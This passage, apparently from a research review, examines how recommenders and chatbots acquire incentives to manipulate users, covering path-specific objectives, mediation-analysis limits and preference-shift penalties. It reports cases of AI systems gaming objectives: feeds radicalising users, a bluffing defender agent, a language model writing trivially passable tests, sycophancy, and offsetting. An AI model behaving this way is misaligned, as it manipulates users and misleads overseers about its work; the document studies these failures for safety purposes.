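Whether a path-specific objective protects users therefore depends on stability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. The paper offers no data for this hypothesis. The hypothesis is also less convincing for someone who gets nearly all their news from one feed, because the competing influences are weaker.

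The paper itself gives an example of how the assumption could fail. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, would also radicalise them. The objective holds the user's views at the baseline and selects the most interesting posts, so it selects the radicalising ones. A feed designed to radicalise the user might choose the same posts.

How far the user moves may depend on how the designer sets the baseline. Suppose we can measure how extreme an opinion is, and a user starts at 0. The posts that interest this user most are always one point more extreme than their current opinion, and each post they read moves them halfway towards it. One feed records the user's opinion every day and scores posts by the latest record. It shows a post at 1, then at 1.5, then at 2, and after ten days the user is at 5. A second feed always scores posts by the user's first-day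 opinion. It shows a post at 1 every day, and after ten days the user is just short of 1. Neither feed has an incentive to change the user, but the first moves them about five times as far.

Farquhar and colleagues use both kinds of fixed value. The ice-cream agent updates the person's position after an accident, while the simulated feed keeps the starting interests throughout. In the extreme-posts example, the permanent baseline limits the damage, but it goes out of date, as the frozen opinion model does.

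It is hard to prove that a state is stable, because however many examples of ordinary behaviour turn out to be harmless, another could still do harm. A manipulable state is, by definition, one that some behaviour would damage, so it can be stable only for the range of behaviour that a system is likely to show. The random feed in the simulation suggests a practical test. A random feed has no aims, so any change it causes in users, compared with having no feed, is a side effect. If that change is large, removing incentives will not be enough. However, a small change would not prove that removing them is enough, since an accurate feed shows people a much narrower range of posts than a random one does.

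Some later definitions of incentive include side effects. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) defines an *impact incentive*, which covers a system's influence on something whether the influence helps it earn reward or is only a by-product. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if successfully optimising it would change users, even if the system gains nothing from the change. A path-specific objective removes only the narrower, instrumental kind of incentive, so by these definitions the feed with the radicalising posts still has an incentive to influence its users.

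### Deception games and language models

Few researchers have applied path-specific objectives since 2022, and no one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model to ignore reward that comes through its user's beliefs. The closest direct application is to deception in two games much simpler than a conversation. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) count an agent as deceiving another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief, and the agent does not share that belief.

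In their war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows which, but the attacker sees only whether the defender holds its position or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and another point for holding if strong or retreating if weak. With ordinary training, the defender always holds. The attacker attacks only when it sees a retreat, so a weak defender that holds gets 2 points, while one that retreats gets 1. The weak defender's bluff meets the definition of deception.

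The experimenters applied a path-specific objective by removing the arrow from the defender's move to the attacker's decision during training. The defender could then gain only the extra point, so it learned to retreat when weak and hold when strong. It was honest because it no longer took the attacker's reaction into account.

The same approach failed in their other game, where an adviser sees a number and a bettor must guess it from the adviser's report. The adviser usually scores when the bettor guesses correctly, but one time in ten it scores more if the bettor makes a particular wrong guess. Because all of the adviser's reward depends on what the bettor does, removing the reward that flows through the bettor made every report equally good for the adviser, and it learned nothing.

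Sahbane and colleagues got better results from a method called *shielding*, which checks each candidate policy for deception and accepts only improvements that pass. The shielded adviser learned to report honestly. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from and, in this version, a check of every possible situation. Checking every situation is feasible in a game with only a handful of them, but not in open-ended conversation.

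A chatbot is much more like the adviser than the defender. People consult it in order to change what they believe, so an objective that excluded all reward through the user's beliefs would leave it with almost nothing to learn from. Designers would instead have to choose which changes in the user can contribute reward. A chemistry tutor, for example, could earn reward through what a pupil learns about chemistry but not through changes in the pupil's politics or dependence on the tutor. This raises the same difficulty that Armstrong and Gorman found with maces, because a pupil's knowledge of chemistry and reliance on the tutor may grow together, and data from ordinary lessons would not show the value of one without the other.

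The closest work on language models is *MONA*, by Farquhar and others at Google DeepMind. It trains each action only on the reward from that step, so it removes all later reward, whether or not that reward flows through the user's state. Each step's reward includes an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without using what actually happened afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. A model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

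This kind of training would remove a chatbot's reward for making a user dependent today to get better ratings next week. It would not remove the reward for flattering the user in the current reply. *MONA* says that the method cannot fix such flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

The learners Krueger and colleagues studied were also short-sighted, but a replacement step outside their own training brought the long-term incentive back. The same could happen if a company trained a chatbot one reply at a time and then kept whichever version had the most returning users. That choice could favour a chatbot that had made its users dependent.

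## Why experiments and logs cannot fully reveal the counterfactual user

Farquhar and colleagues computed their path-specific objective in a simulation. For a feed that acts on real people over more than one step, a company generally cannot compute this objective from experiments, however large they are. The reason comes from *mediation analysis*, the branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it.

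### A feed with two steps

Suppose a feed shows a user a post, A, that links to an article, and S is whether the user finishes the article. Finishing it earns the feed some reward directly. It also affects Z, the user's later interest in the topic, which affects the reward too.

The designer wants to count the reward from offering an article that the user finishes, but not the reward from changing the user's interests. Both routes run from A through S to the reward, and only the excluded route also passes through Z after S.

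This causes a problem when the designer compares a new post with the default one. The counted route needs the value S would have after the new post. The excluded route needs the value S would have after the default post, because the user's baseline interest depends on whether they would have finished the default article. If a user would finish only the new article, the calculation has to assume both that they finished, on the counted route, and that they didn't, on the excluded route.

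Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if a counted route from the cause to the outcome passes through it and an excluded route also leads from it to the outcome. They prove that, in a causal model without hidden common causes, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The theorem assumes ideal experiments, in which researchers can set any of the model's variables to any value and observe an unlimited number of people.

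"Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects" uses AZT, a harsh AIDS drug, as its main example. In its diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question can't be answered with experiments, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, which makes it a recanting witness. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

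Farquhar and colleagues apply the theorem to their own objective. The robust state after the system's first action affects both later rewards and the later delicate state, so it is a recanting witness. They conclude that experiments can identify the objective only for effects within a single step. They state the theorem's condition backwards, but this conclusion is correct.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

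This example, with invented numbers, shows what experiments and logs cannot reveal. Let S be 1 if the user finishes the article and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if the user is interested later and 0 otherwise. Finishing always creates interest and giving up always prevents it, so Z equals S. The reward is S × Z. Under each post, half of all users finish the article.

In the *same-readers* model, the same people would finish either the new article or the default one. In the *opposite-readers* model, the people who finish the new article are exactly those who would not have finished the default.

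| Model | Share of users | Finish default article? | Finish new article? | Reward from new post with baseline interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same readers | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Same readers | 1/2 | No | No | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Opposite readers | 1/2 | Yes | No | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Opposite readers | 1/2 | No | Yes | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The path-specific value of the new post is the average of the last column, which is 1/2 in the same-readers model and 0 in the opposite-readers model. The default post is worth 1/2 in both, so the designer needs to know which model is correct to tell whether the new post is as good as the default or worthless.

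No experiment can settle which of the two models is right, because the results are the same in both. Whether the company shows everyone the default post or the new one, half of them finish it, half become interested and the average reward is 1/2. If the company somehow makes everyone finish, everyone becomes interested and the reward is 1, whichever post they saw. If it fixes everyone's later interest at 1 without intervening on whether they finish, the average reward is 1/2 again.

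The path-specific value here is the share of users who would finish both articles. Experiments can measure what share would finish each one, but not how much the two groups overlap. Avin and colleagues prove the theorem with a less extreme pair of models that has the same gap. Each model has three equally common kinds of person, and the path-specific probability of the outcome is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

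The same gap appears in Steen and Vansteelandt's job-search example. The workshops may raise people's confidence in their own abilities, which may improve their mood directly and also help them find work. Working out how much of the benefit comes from finding work therefore requires knowing how each person's confidence after the workshop relates to what it would have been after the booklet. That relationship is the only quantity in the formula that can't come from data.

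Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. In the two-step feed, if the reward were S + Z instead of S × Z, the new post would be worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in both models, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. A designer who assumed an additive reward could therefore estimate the value from an experiment. But an article probably earns more from an interested reader than from an uninterested one, which a purely additive model leaves out.

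### Cross-world independence

Removing the recanting witness makes the problem easier but still leaves an assumption that no experiment can check. Suppose finishing an article doesn't affect later interest, and the post affects interest directly. The designer still wants to combine the new post with the interest that the default post would have produced, and no user ever experiences that combination.

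The usual solution is to estimate two things separately and put them together:

average of Y(a, Z(b)) = Σ E[Y | a, z] × P(z | b),

where the sum runs over all levels of interest z. The first factor is the average reward among people who saw the new post a and have interest z. The second is the share of people with interest z after the default post b. In a randomised experiment, the people who saw a and the people who saw b are different people.

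Multiplying the two factors is justified if Y(a, z) is statistically independent of Z(b). This condition is called *cross-world independence* because it relates a user's reward in a world with the new post to the same user's interest in a world with the default post. Under this condition, knowing how interested a user would have been after the default post doesn't help predict the reward they would bring after the new post with their interest fixed at z. Designers can relax the condition by requiring independence only among users with the same measured characteristics, such as age or past interests.

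Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how the condition can fail even when experiments can detect no problem. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves older people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. Some patients carry a gene that damages the knee joint and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, the gene slows their walking, but they have no scar. With surgery, the gene can't affect the artificial joint, but the scarring it causes lowers their quality of life. The gene therefore doesn't confound the relation between walking speed and quality of life within either group. But it does link a patient's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery, and the calculation assumes that no such link exists.

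No study has found a gene with all of these properties, but the example shows what a researcher would have to rule out. Similarly, a feed's designer would have to rule out any hidden trait that affects both users' interest under the default feed and their clicks under the new one.

Statisticians disagree about whether to make this assumption. Pearl's standard models include it because they assume that the background factors behind different variables are independent. The recanting witness theorem relies on such a model to show that effects without a recanting witness are identifiable. James Robins and others prefer models that make assumptions about only one world at a time. In those models, even the simplest natural direct effect is not identifiable without further assumptions.

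Checking the assumption directly would require observing the same person under both conditions. Andrews and Didelez explain that this requires a crossover trial without carry-over, in which researchers treat someone, return everything to how it was before, and then observe the same person untreated. This is rarely possible even in medicine. In a study of a feed, the carry-over is the effect being studied. If a month of partisan posts changes someone's opinions, the researchers can't start again with the person as they were.

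### Ways round the problem and their costs

In a simulation, unlike in a crossover trial, a programmer can reset the user and run both posts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers can also assume the necessary independence in a simulated environment. But the answer then depends on choices that real data can't correct. Suppose a programmer gives each simulated user a random number between 0 and 1 and has them finish an article if the number is below 0.5. If the program uses the same number for both posts, it reproduces the same-readers model, and the new post's value is 1/2. If it draws a fresh number for each post, the value is 1/4. Both programs match the results of every possible experiment on the two-step feed, so a programmer might choose between them without noticing that the choice changes the new post's value.

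Another approach is to calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit the data, instead of a single value. If a share p of users finish the new article and a share q finish the default one, the share who would finish both lies between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. With p and q both at 50%, the bounds are 0% and 50%, which are the values in the two models. With both at 90%, they are 80% and 90%. Andrews and Didelez warn against reading such bounds as confidence intervals, which shrink as a study grows. Even an infinitely large study would leave a gap between these bounds. Andrews and Didelez still recommend reporting the bounds, because wide ones show that any more precise figure depends heavily on untestable assumptions.

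Knowing more about users can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the users are cyclists, and 90% of cyclists and 10% of other users finish each article. Half of all users still finish each one, but now at least 80% of cyclists must be people who would finish both. The share of all users who would finish both is therefore between 40% and 50%, which rules out the opposite-readers model.

The extreme case is a trait that fully determines what a user would do under the default post. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, call this a *susceptibility marker*. For example, a contaminated water source might determine whether a household's tap water would be contaminated if nobody added chlorine. If a company had a marker for who would finish the default article, it could show the new post to the marked users and count how many finished,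 which would be all of them in the same-readers model and none in the opposite-readers model. Nabi and Benkeser also require that people without the marker finish neither article, which excludes the opposite-readers model by assumption. They don't claim that such markers exist in most settings, and it is hard to think of one for a news feed.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser have developed an approach called *separable treatments*, which avoids cross-world comparisons by asking instead about the effects of parts of a treatment that could be given separately. Nabi and Benkeser mention vaccines, where one ingredient might produce immunity and another the side effects. For a feed, the parts might be an article and its headline. If the article affected the reward only by suiting the user's existing interests, and the headline affected it only by changing those interests, the company could run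 an ordinary experiment, serving a real post that pairs the new article with the default headline and measuring the reward.

This works only if the treatment can be split in this way, and a headline that changes someone's interests will often also affect whether they read the article. It also would not help with the two-step feed, where anything that gets more people to finish the article also changes their later interest, so no part of the post can affect the reward only through the path that the objective counts.

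Two papers from 2026 use *proxy variables*, measured variables that carry information about an unmeasured one. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether prenatal care prevents premature births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. Earlier analyses had suggested, oddly, that good care raised the risk through preeclampsia. One possible explanation is that care prompts women to stop smoking, and withdrawal then makes preeclampsia worse. Smoking is a recanting witness because it affects premature birth both through preeclampsia and in other ways. The paper isolates the part of the effect that runs through preeclampsia without involving smoking, and uses proxies for unrecorded influences such as exposure to violence or racism. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) extends the approach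 to cases where the recanting witness is unmeasured.

The proxies must reflect all the relevant variation in the hidden variable, so if it has five categories, each proxy generally needs at least five. Both papers still assume cross-world independence. They also estimate only the effect along a route that bypasses the witness, but in the two-step feed all the reward the designer wants to count comes from people finishing the article. The methods would be more useful for a feed where some of the counted reward bypasses finishing, for instance because users also like a post's photograph.

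The *recanting twin*, which Díaz introduced in 2023, replaces the witness on one route with a random draw from the same distribution. In the two-step feed, this means judging each user's reading of the new article by the later interest of a randomly chosen user who saw the default post. Half the users finish, and half the random draws are interested, so the value is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An experiment can identify this number, which is the same in both models. But it doesn't equal the path-specific value, which is 1/2 in one model and 0 in the other.

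Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared the substitute with the natural path-specific effect in 320 simulated settings, across four scenarios where a treatment could help some people and harm others through the same route. Depending on the scenario, the two effects had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and gave different rankings of the routes in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which is what distinguishes the same-readers model from the opposite-readers model. The two effects agree in sign if the treatment pushes everyone in the same direction along each route. A feed is unlikely to meet that condition, because a post that draws one person towards a cause may put another off it.

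Using the substitute also means comparing each user with another person's baseline instead of their own, or at best with the baseline of someone who has the same measured characteristics.

### Preferences behind the choices

The two-step feed assumes that the company can observe Z. In practice, it sees what people choose and has to infer what they want. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual way of doing this for language models. Each person privately assigns a reward r to each of two answers, and the probability that they prefer answer y to answer y′ is

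σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so choices can't show how much someone likes either answer. If a year of scrolling reduced a user's enjoyment of every post by the same amount, their choices between posts would stay the same, and a baseline comparison based on those choices would show no change.

We also may not be able to tell from someone's choices whether their preference has become stronger or they are choosing less randomly. Suppose someone picks cycling posts over football posts 73% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. According to the formula, the difference in reward has doubled from 1 to 2. But people can also become more or less consistent in their choices. We can include this by multiplying the difference by a number β, which is higher when a person's choices are more consistent. The change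 from 73% to 88% then also fits a person whose difference in reward stayed at 1 while their β rose from 1 to 2, perhaps because they had learned to recognise posts they would enjoy. A designer who penalises changes in preference would want to treat these cases differently, but would have to assume something about β or ask people directly.

Another weakness of conversation data is that users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A model trained on their ratings may wrongly conclude that specialised questions call for technical answers, whoever asks them. Adjusting for expertise would remove this error, but only if the company knows which users are experts and has seen other people ask similar questions. If only experts ask about a rare disease, the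 data can't show what kind of answer a patient would prefer.

### What recommender logs leave out

Recommender logs record what a system showed people and what they did next. They are much larger than any experiment, but the system chose the content by predicting what each user would like. Suppose a feed shows political posts mainly to people who are predicted to enjoy politics. A month later, those people will be more interested in politics than everyone else, even if the posts had no effect on anyone's interests. An analyst who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute to the posts a difference that existed before the feed showed them.

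Statisticians call this *confounding*, when something affects both the treatment people receive and their outcome. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that ordinary engineering practices reintroduce confounding into recommenders. They observe that it should otherwise be easy to deal with, because the company knows every input its system used to choose a post and analysts can adjust for all of them.

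In one simulation, a team trains a model to predict clicks from a single feature of each user, such as age. The next day's recommendations use only that feature, and the model works well. Adding a second feature, such as location, improves the recommendations. The team later decides that the second feature isn't worth the engineering cost and retrains the original model on the latest log. But location affected both which posts people saw in that log and which ones they clicked. The retrained model therefore credits some posts with clicks that were due to location, and the click rate falls. The click rate recovers a day later, once the model trains on recommendations made without location. If the team instead runs both versions side by side and trains them on a shared log, the error lasts as long as the test does.

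Careful adjustment can fix these errors in predicting clicks. It helps less with finding a user's baseline, because earlier recommendations shaped the click history that analysts would adjust for. Comparing people with the same history shows how a post affects people who are now alike, but not what their interests would have been if the feed had treated them differently from the start.

Logs also contain few people who followed the baseline. Many companies show a small share of random posts to explore what users like, so they have plenty of data on how people respond to a single random post, but a baseline of random content requires data on long runs of them. If a feed picks one post in ten at random, the chance that a given user sees twenty random posts in a row is one in 10²⁰, so the log will contain no such user. A new policy creates a similar difficulty, because it may lead users to interests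 that nobody developed under the old one. In both cases, a model has to extrapolate, and more data from the old policy won't show whether it does so correctly.

### What a randomised trial can establish

A company can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning some users to its usual feed and others to the baseline for several months. Randomization keeps predicted taste from confounding the comparison, and the trial provides the long periods of baseline exposure that logs lack. If the company also measures interest well, and users in one group don't affect those in the other, the difference between the groups' average interest identifies the feed's average total influence on interest. This requires no assumption about cross-world independence, because each average is measured under only one feed.

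The average influence doesn't show how much came by each route or how any one person would have developed. In both versions of the two-step feed, the proportion of users who become interested in the topic is one half whichever post they see, so a trial would correctly estimate an average influence of zero. Yet the new post changes nobody in the same-readers model, while in the opposite-readers model it makes everyone's later interest the reverse of what it would have been.

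This matters for more than path-specific objectives. If a designer penalises a feed for each user's distance from their own baseline, the penalty would be zero in the same-readers model and at its maximum in the opposite-readers model. A penalty on only the difference between group averages would be zero in both. A trial can measure this second penalty, but it allows a feed to push half its users one way and half the other.

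Averages for smaller groups can reveal some of these opposing changes. If the new post attracts cyclists and puts off everyone else, a trial that reports the two groups separately will show one average going up and the other going down. This works only for traits that the company recorded before the trial began. If the people who gain interest match the people who lose it on every recorded trait, their changes cancel out in every group, and the trial's results are the same as if the post had changed nobody.

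## A recommender penalised for departing from natural preference change

A randomised trial can measure a feed's influence only after people have used the feed. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating that influence before anyone uses a new recommender, and training the recommender to limit the influence. They compare each user's preferences with two baselines, the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed on a random feed.

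### Simulating a feed that nobody has used

The method starts with logs from earlier recommenders. Each log lists the *slates* (sets of items) a user was shown and the item the user chose from each. A neural network takes this history as input and estimates the user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the designers have to assume a *choice model*, a formula that turns preferences into the probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the choices implied by its estimates match the choices users made.

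The designers test a new recommender on a simulated user. The recommender picks a slate, and the designers draw the user's choice from the network's predictions, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would develop.

The baseline is harder to forecast, because the users in the logs have already spent time on some other feed. A second network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third uses those preferences to predict how the user would have changed on a different feed. The networks don't recover the rest of the user's initial state of mind, such as what they expected the feed to offer. In the paper's tests, these counterfactual estimates were generally less accurate than forecasts of a user's next step.

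Carroll and colleagues list *safe shifts*, which are courses of preference change that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They do not try to define harmful change itself. One safe shift is no change at all, which they call a "very crude" proposal. The other is the *natural preference shift*, the change a user would undergo on a random feed. Such a list will leave out many harmless changes, so the method will sometimes penalise a recommender for causing one of them.

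### What the penalty measures

The paper represents each item x and each set of preferences u as a vector, and the user's engagement with the item as the product x·u. If x_t is the item the user chooses at step t, the distance between the preferences a recommender induces and the safe ones is

D = Σ E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(safe)],

where the sum runs over all steps. This is how much more the user enjoys the items they chose than they would have with safe preferences.

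In the paper's simulation, every item and every preference is a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a user starts at 130°, would have drifted to 80° on a random feed, and has been drawn to 270° by the recommender. Engagement with an item at 270° is 1 under the user's current preferences, −0.77 under their initial preferences and −0.98 under their natural ones, which are those they would have developed on the random feed. Subtracting each of the last two values from 1 gives a distance of 1.77 from the initial preferences and 1.98 from the natural ones.

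A change in the user's preferences affects D only if it changes how much they enjoy the items they choose from the feed, so D is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If an item lies halfway between the induced and the safe preferences, both versions of the user enjoy it equally and D is zero, however far apart the preferences are. D is negative when the safe user would have liked the items more.

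The recommender's training objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones. Multiplying this out gives, for each step,

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u_0 + ν₂ x_t·u_t(natural).

So the penalised objective is a weighted sum of engagement as judged by the current user, the initial user and the naturally shifted user. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally, which means setting both penalties to one third. With these weights, the item at 270° scores −0.25. An item at 105°, chosen by a user whose preferences are also at 105°, scores 0.94 because the initial and naturally shifted users would have liked it nearly as much.

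What the paper calls a penalty mostly scores items by the baseline user's preferences, and it does not remove the recommender's incentive to change people. A third of the score still comes from pleasing the current user, so the recommender gains if that user's tastes become easier to satisfy. The other two thirds also depend on the user's current tastes, because the user chooses the items. A recommender can raise those terms by keeping people's tastes close to the baseline, so that they pick what the baseline user would have enjoyed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that penalising only the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are. They combine the terms to hedge between imperfect definitions of value.

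### Users on a circle

The simulated users start with preferences clustered around 130°. After each choice, their preferences shift towards ones they expect the feed to satisfy, following a rule that the experimenters adapted from an economic model. Users expect future slates to resemble whatever was most common in the latest one, so a feed that concentrates on one topic draws their preferences towards that topic.

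Users near 80° and 270° choose more consistently and so engage more with the feed, especially near 270°. On a random feed, most users drift towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction drives them to 270° instead. A short-sighted recommender, which maximises only the engagement from the current slate, also pushes them towards 270°, but less strongly.

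The experimenters first trained and tested recommenders with full access to the rules that govern these users. Each score below is the total engagement over a whole interaction, with each choice worth at most 1.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
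| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning gets the most engagement, but from items that the initial users would have found worthless on balance and that the naturally shifted users would have disliked. With the penalty, the learner recommends items that all three versions of the user enjoy, but its engagement drops by about 30%, to below that of the short-sighted recommender. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

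The sum of the three scores rises from about 6 to about 16 with the penalty. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise shows that the training worked, but is only weak evidence about whether users are better off. Plots of users' preferences are better evidence, and they show that the penalised recommender leaves those preferences much closer to where they started and to where they would have drifted naturally.

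The experiment also does not show how often recommenders manipulate people in practice. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users.

### Errors in the learned simulator

A company doesn't know the rules by which its users change, so it would have to train and test its recommender on the learned user model. The experimenters also tried this, using a model built from 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. A penalised recommender trained entirely on this model had a total score of 15.52 with the original simulated users, almost as high as the 16.05 for one trained on those users directly.

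The model was much less reliable at estimating how far a recommender had shifted people's preferences. This table compares its estimates with the true scores by natural preferences.

| Reinforcement learner | Trained on | True score | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Original users | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| No penalty | Learned model | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalty | Original users | 4.57 | 3.88 |
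| Penalty | Learned model | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The errors are largest for the two recommenders that changed people most, and both make the recommender look better than it was. One likely reason is that the model has to infer a user's original tastes from choices they made on the feed being tested. Once a feed has moved someone's tastes to 270°, their choices look like those of a person who always had those tastes.

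Carroll and colleagues stress that the model still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, which is enough for choosing between two candidates but not for applying a safety threshold. A company that used the model to reject any feed with a negative score under natural preferences would have approved both unpenalised recommenders.

The errors would probably be worse with real logs. In half the simulated histories, the feed picked a slate at random from a fixed set at each step. In the other half, it showed the random feed's own slate 80% of the time. At that rate, about 11% of the histories in the second half, or more than 500, would follow the baseline for all ten steps. The feed never chose slates to suit the user, so the data had none of the confounding that personalised recommendations create.

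The closest real dataset, *KuaiRand* (2022), lacks the long runs of random content that the baseline requires. It comes from the video app Kuaishou, which replaced single videos in people's ordinary recommendations with random ones. The dataset has 1,186,059 replacements for 27,285 users, or about 43 each, scattered among videos that the app chose for them.

The method also depends on the assumed choice model, because choices alone do not determine preferences. The network still estimated preferences well when the experimenters gave it a choice model with moderately wrong figures for how consistently users choose, but larger errors led to worse results. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less accurately, so designers could notice some mistakes without observing preferences. But the users in these experiments always had to pick something from the slate, whereas real people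 can ignore a feed or close it.

### How natural a random feed is

Carroll and colleagues use the random feed as a stand-in for their ideal baseline, a person who could take in all the available content. Such a person could ignore most of that content, whereas someone on a random feed sees a sample of whatever the platform stocks. If two thirds of the films on a service are horror, so are two thirds of the films on its random feed. The paper's simulated users adapt to what they expect to see, so on this service they would become horror fans, and the baseline would count that change as natural. The experiment avoids the problem by spreading its content evenly around the circle. On a real platform, creators make more of what earlier recommenders promoted, so even a random sample carries some of those recommenders' influence.

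*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 users scrolling through recommendations that contained only action and horror films. The simulated users rated 500 randomly chosen films along the way. They tended to rate action and horror higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and most very different genres lower. The language models may only be reproducing descriptions of the effects of repeated exposure from their training data, so this is weak evidence about people. It does show that a simulated baseline can shift with the catalogue.

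It is also unclear why natural change should be the standard. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but the use of random slates "lacking". They object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. The penalty would count against a feed that brought this about, because the feed would move its user away from the natural course. The penalty would also count against a feed that made someone enjoy a thing they wished they didn't.

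Ashton and Franklin argue that no causal analysis can separate these cases, and that a recommender has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. It could warn people how an item might change them, much as film ratings warn about content, and let them decide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests a simple version, in which Meta asks people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and its recommender takes the answer into account. This replaces the hypothetical user with the user's stated wishes. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could then try to change the meta-preferences, so a designer would still need a way to tell whether the wishes were the user's own.

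### Where the comparison starts

Researchers who study side effects had already faced the choice of baseline in toy worlds like the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt. In these worlds, Krakovna and colleagues favoured *stepwise inaction*, which compares each step with doing nothing at that step. They credit it to Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, whose *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that this penalty made agents more cautious even when the other goals were random.

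The recommender's two safe shifts correspond to the simpler baselines in that research. Initial preferences are a starting state, and natural shifts are what would have happened if the recommender had done nothing from the start, where showing a random feed counts as doing nothing.

A baseline that runs from the start can lead to *offsetting*, which is what the agent does when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt. Suppose a health app earns 10 points when a user completes a course to stop smoking, and loses 1 point for every month in which the user's smoking differs from what it would have been without the app. If a user who would have gone on smoking stays off cigarettes for two years, the app scores 10 − 24 = −14. If the app tempts them back after one month, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. The highest-scoring plan is to help the user quit and then get them smoking again.

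The natural-shift penalty has the same weakness. If a recommender has introduced someone to jazz, which they would never have found on a random feed, every jazz track they enjoy scores poorly with both baseline users, so the recommender may gain by steering them away from jazz.

Stepwise inaction removes the app's incentive to tempt the user back to smoking, because once they have quit, doing nothing leaves them a non-smoker and tempting them back would bring a new penalty. But earlier influence becomes part of this baseline, so gradual change brings only a small penalty. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by one point a day for 100 days, and each day's penalty equals the distance from the baseline. Measured against stepwise inaction, the penalty is 1 point a day, or 100 in total. Measured from the start, it is 1 point on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, for a total of 5,050.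 Stepwise inaction would also penalise the feed if it later tried to reverse the change.

It is sometimes desirable for an agent to offset the effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction with a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under a baseline of inaction from the start, the vase stays intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise version in their earlier paper, but here they recommend comparing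 with inaction from the start.

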